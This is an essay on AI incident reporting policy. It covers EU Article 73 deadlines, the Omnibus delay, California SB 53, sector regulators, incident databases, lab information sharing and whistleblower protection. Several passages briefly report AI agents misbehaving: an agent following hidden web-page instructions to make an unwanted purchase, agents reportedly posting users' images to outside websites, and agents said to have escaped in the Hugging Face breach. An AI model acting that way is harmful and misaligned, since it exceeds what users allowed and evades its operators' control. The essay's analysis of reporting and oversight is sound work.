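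Suppose a system that controls part of a regional power grid fails and someone dies. The company that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, must tell the provider, and the provider must tell the authority, according to Agent Liability EU, an unofficial guide. The provider must report a death within 10 days, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two, and most other serious incidents within 15. The period can start when the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so if the deployer takes three weeks to tell the provider, the provider could miss the deadline before it learns of the incident.

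Article 73 requires more after the first report than SB 53 does. The provider must investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of being notified.

Most reports will go to the national authority where the incident occurred, which must immediately notify the Commission. If the same company made both the system and the general-purpose model inside it, the report will usually go to the Commission's AI Office instead. Either way, Commission officials could notice that a hiring tool had failed in the same way in Spain and Poland. This would also work for a product built on an open-weight model, because the company selling the product has to report no matter who trained the model.

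#### The delay and the gaps

The European Union's amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. As a result, according to the Latvian central bank's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, the reporting duty begins on December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as hiring and policing, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. Older guidance that gives August 2026 as the start date is out of date.

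The Omnibus also exempts many systems already in use. A system on the market before the relevant date comes under these rules only if its design later changes significantly, although providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private employer could therefore keep using a hiring tool from 2026 for years without its maker having to report a serious incident.

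The definition of a serious incident leaves out most hacking. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* applies it to the Hugging Face breach. Hugging Face was not critical infrastructure, and nobody had shown a sufficiently serious breach of fundamental rights, so the incident could qualify only as harm to property. For AI systems, "property" seems to mean physical objects, so a breach that damages only data would not count. The rules would not have covered the attackers in Britain and Japan anyway, since criminals do not put high-risk systems on the market. A doctor who asks an ordinary chatbot for a second opinion is probably not using a high-risk system either.

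### Sector regulators, databases and the public

For many harms, the EU leaves reporting to the regulators that already oversee the sector. If an AI system is part of a medical device, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, and injuries fall under the medical-device rules. The same division applies to providers that already have an equivalent reporting duty under other EU laws.

This arrangement is useful because a medical regulator can judge whether a dose was dangerous, and a bank examiner knows what ordinary lending looks like. But one model may be part of a medical device, a credit-scoring system and a tool for allocating benefits. If it makes the same mistake in all three, three regulators may each receive one puzzling report. The regulators could find the connection much more easily if every form included questions about whether AI played a part and, if so, which model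 and version, and if they shared the answers.

Public databases can bring such cases together, but they depend mostly on what has already become public. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone. For its entry on the Hugging Face breach, *Incident 1604*, the editor built a timeline from 12 sources, including newspapers, outside researchers and the two companies' statements. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects incidents automatically from the news. Neither would include the case of the hospital that saw one dangerous dose in five years unless someone submitted a report or told a journalist. Their totals also rise when the press covers AI more, so the databases are better for studying particular cases than for measuring how common a harm is.

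Public sources also reveal little about why an agent failed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) treats an incident as the result of a chain of causes, which can include training choices and the conditions the agent was working in. Suppose an agent reads a web page with hidden instructions and makes a purchase nobody wanted. To find the cause, an investigator needs the user's request, the pages the agent visited and the reasoning it wrote. Existing reporting relies largely on public data, and the paper notes that this data leaves out an agent's reasoning and browser history. The agent's developer or the business using it would have to supply them.

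Under the California Legislature's *CA SB53*, members of the public can report critical safety incidents to Cal OES, but almost nothing they see in daily life will qualify. A patient hurt by a chatbot's bad advice has not witnessed a catastrophe and probably has not witnessed a loss of control. The form must ask about internal use of the model, which an outsider can rarely know about, and Cal OES does not have to review the answers. The state could make this channel much more useful by accepting reports of less severe harms and passing them to the medical board, the banking regulator or whoever else could act on them.

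### What only a lab can report

Labs still have information that no customer or regulator has, even if most of the harm happens elsewhere. The company that runs the dosage tool's model could search five million uses for the error that each hospital sees once in five years. It would not know which patients were hurt, but it could tell every hospital what to look for. The AI Incident Database lists a real case from September 2026, in which OpenAI's agents reportedly posted ChatGPT users' images to outside websites 53 times. A user who found one of these images could not have known about the others.

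Lab employees can also reveal that a company knew about a defect and sold the product anyway. A customer can show that a tool failed, but can seldom show that its maker expected the failure. According to a New York Times article in the database's entry on the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees warned top executives about security months before the agents escaped, and the executives ignored them. If a similar warning concerned a model that hospitals were already using, the hospitals would urgently need to hear it.

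From December 2027, EU law will give some business customers a right to this kind of information. When one company turns another's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider will have to disclose the "known limitations and failure modes" relevant to compliance. But the original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one, and cautious companies may add that to their terms.

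A lab can also warn defenders about a new capability before open models match it. On December 1, 2026, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their security because two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. The agency called this "a significant step up in cyber capability" (KBY Technologies, *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, 2026) and advised organisations to expose less of their systems to the internet. If a lab uses a model internally for three months before its commercial release, and open models match it six months after that release, a confidential report from the lab's first tests would give defenders nine months to prepare instead of six.

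The labs already share some of this information with one another. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an agreement under which members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, share information about vulnerabilities, threats such as unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The agreement is limited to national security and public safety, and the institute found few details of how companies use it. The Forum writes in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that actionable information should reach "the right sets of actors" in time. For a flaw in a dosage tool, those actors include hospital pharmacists, who are not part of the labs' agreement.

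### Protecting employees of firms that use AI

If hospitals and banks hold the evidence, many of the potential whistleblowers work there too. SB 53 does not protect them, because its whistleblower rules cover only certain employees of frontier developers. California's general whistleblower law protects a nurse who reports something illegal, but using a poor AI tool may be legal.

Extending SB 53's protection to these employees would achieve little, because the danger would still have to meet the act's threshold for a catastrophe, and a nurse who has seen two wrong doses could seldom show that. New York's standard fits better, since it covers a serious danger to even one person. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act could also help, because it covers the use of AI as well as its development.

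Employees in the EU are already protected when they report a breach of the AI Act. But the Act's main duties for high-risk systems do not begin until December 2027, so for now a hospital or bank employee may find a dangerous system but have no breach of the Act to report.

Legislatures should use general employment law to protect reports of serious dangers, whatever technology causes them, and let employees take those reports to the regulator for their sector. A bank clerk should not need to know whether an algorithm counts as AI before deciding whether it is safe to speak. Employers could object that a special law is unnecessary because healthcare and finance have their own whistleblower rules, and they would be partly right. They could also object that every dispute over new software might become a safety complaint. Requiring employees to have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists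 would limit weak complaints, as it does at the labs.

### Whether the labs take attention from everyday harms

Critics of frontier AI laws can argue that officials who watch a few labs for a catastrophe have less time for people whom AI is already harming. A legislature has limited time for hearings, and AI experts are scarce. An engineer hired to read internal-use summaries cannot also help a housing agency learn why its software rejects certain tenants.

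The EU's timetable seems to support this objection, because the Omnibus delayed the duties for uses such as hiring and policing by 16 months while those for general-purpose models stayed in force. But Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) attributes the delay partly to difficulties with technical standards, and watching the labs less closely would not have produced those standards sooner.

Watching the labs also takes fewer people than handling everyday incidents. Permanent inspection teams at all the large developers would need about 20 people at most. If Japan's commission spent two hours on each of the 830 reports it received in early October, it would need ten people working for a month, and those reports concern only one kind of harm in one country. Cutting the lab channels would therefore free few people for everyday harms, although some of them would have skills that sector regulators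 badly need.

The objection is strongest against laws like SB 53, which give the public a channel but exclude almost everything the public sees. It is weaker against the lab channels, since some of the information reported through them would also help hospitals and banks. The last column of the table below gives the downside of each channel if progress follows the picture under which that channel is less useful.

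| Channel | Value if progress is research-led | Value if progress is diffusion-led | Cost if the less favourable picture is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports from labs | High if they include near-misses, low under SB 53's current trigger | Moderate, mainly for flaws that affect many customers | Low, a small staff reads reports that matter little |
| Internal-use summaries | High if officials can check the evidence, otherwise low | Low, apart from early warning of skills that open models may soon have | Low, 20 to 32 documents a year in California |
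| Protection for lab employees | High while enough people still see the work | Moderate, mainly for defects that a company hides | Low, some mistaken reports and less open discussion in labs |
| Inspectors inside labs | High | Low | Moderate, sector regulators lose up to 20 scarce experts |
| Duties like Article 73 on providers and deployers | Low, because the most dangerous model may have no customers | High for serious harm, low for small or scattered harms | Moderate, many companies have to set up reporting procedures |
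| Sector regulators and cyber agencies | Low until a model harms someone outside the lab | High, especially if their forms ask about AI | Low, because most of these offices already exist |
| Public databases and reports from the public | Low | Moderate, good for studying cases but poor for counting them | Very low |
| Protection for employees of firms that use AI | Low | High if it covers dangers well below a catastrophe | Low to moderate, regulators have more complaints to sort |
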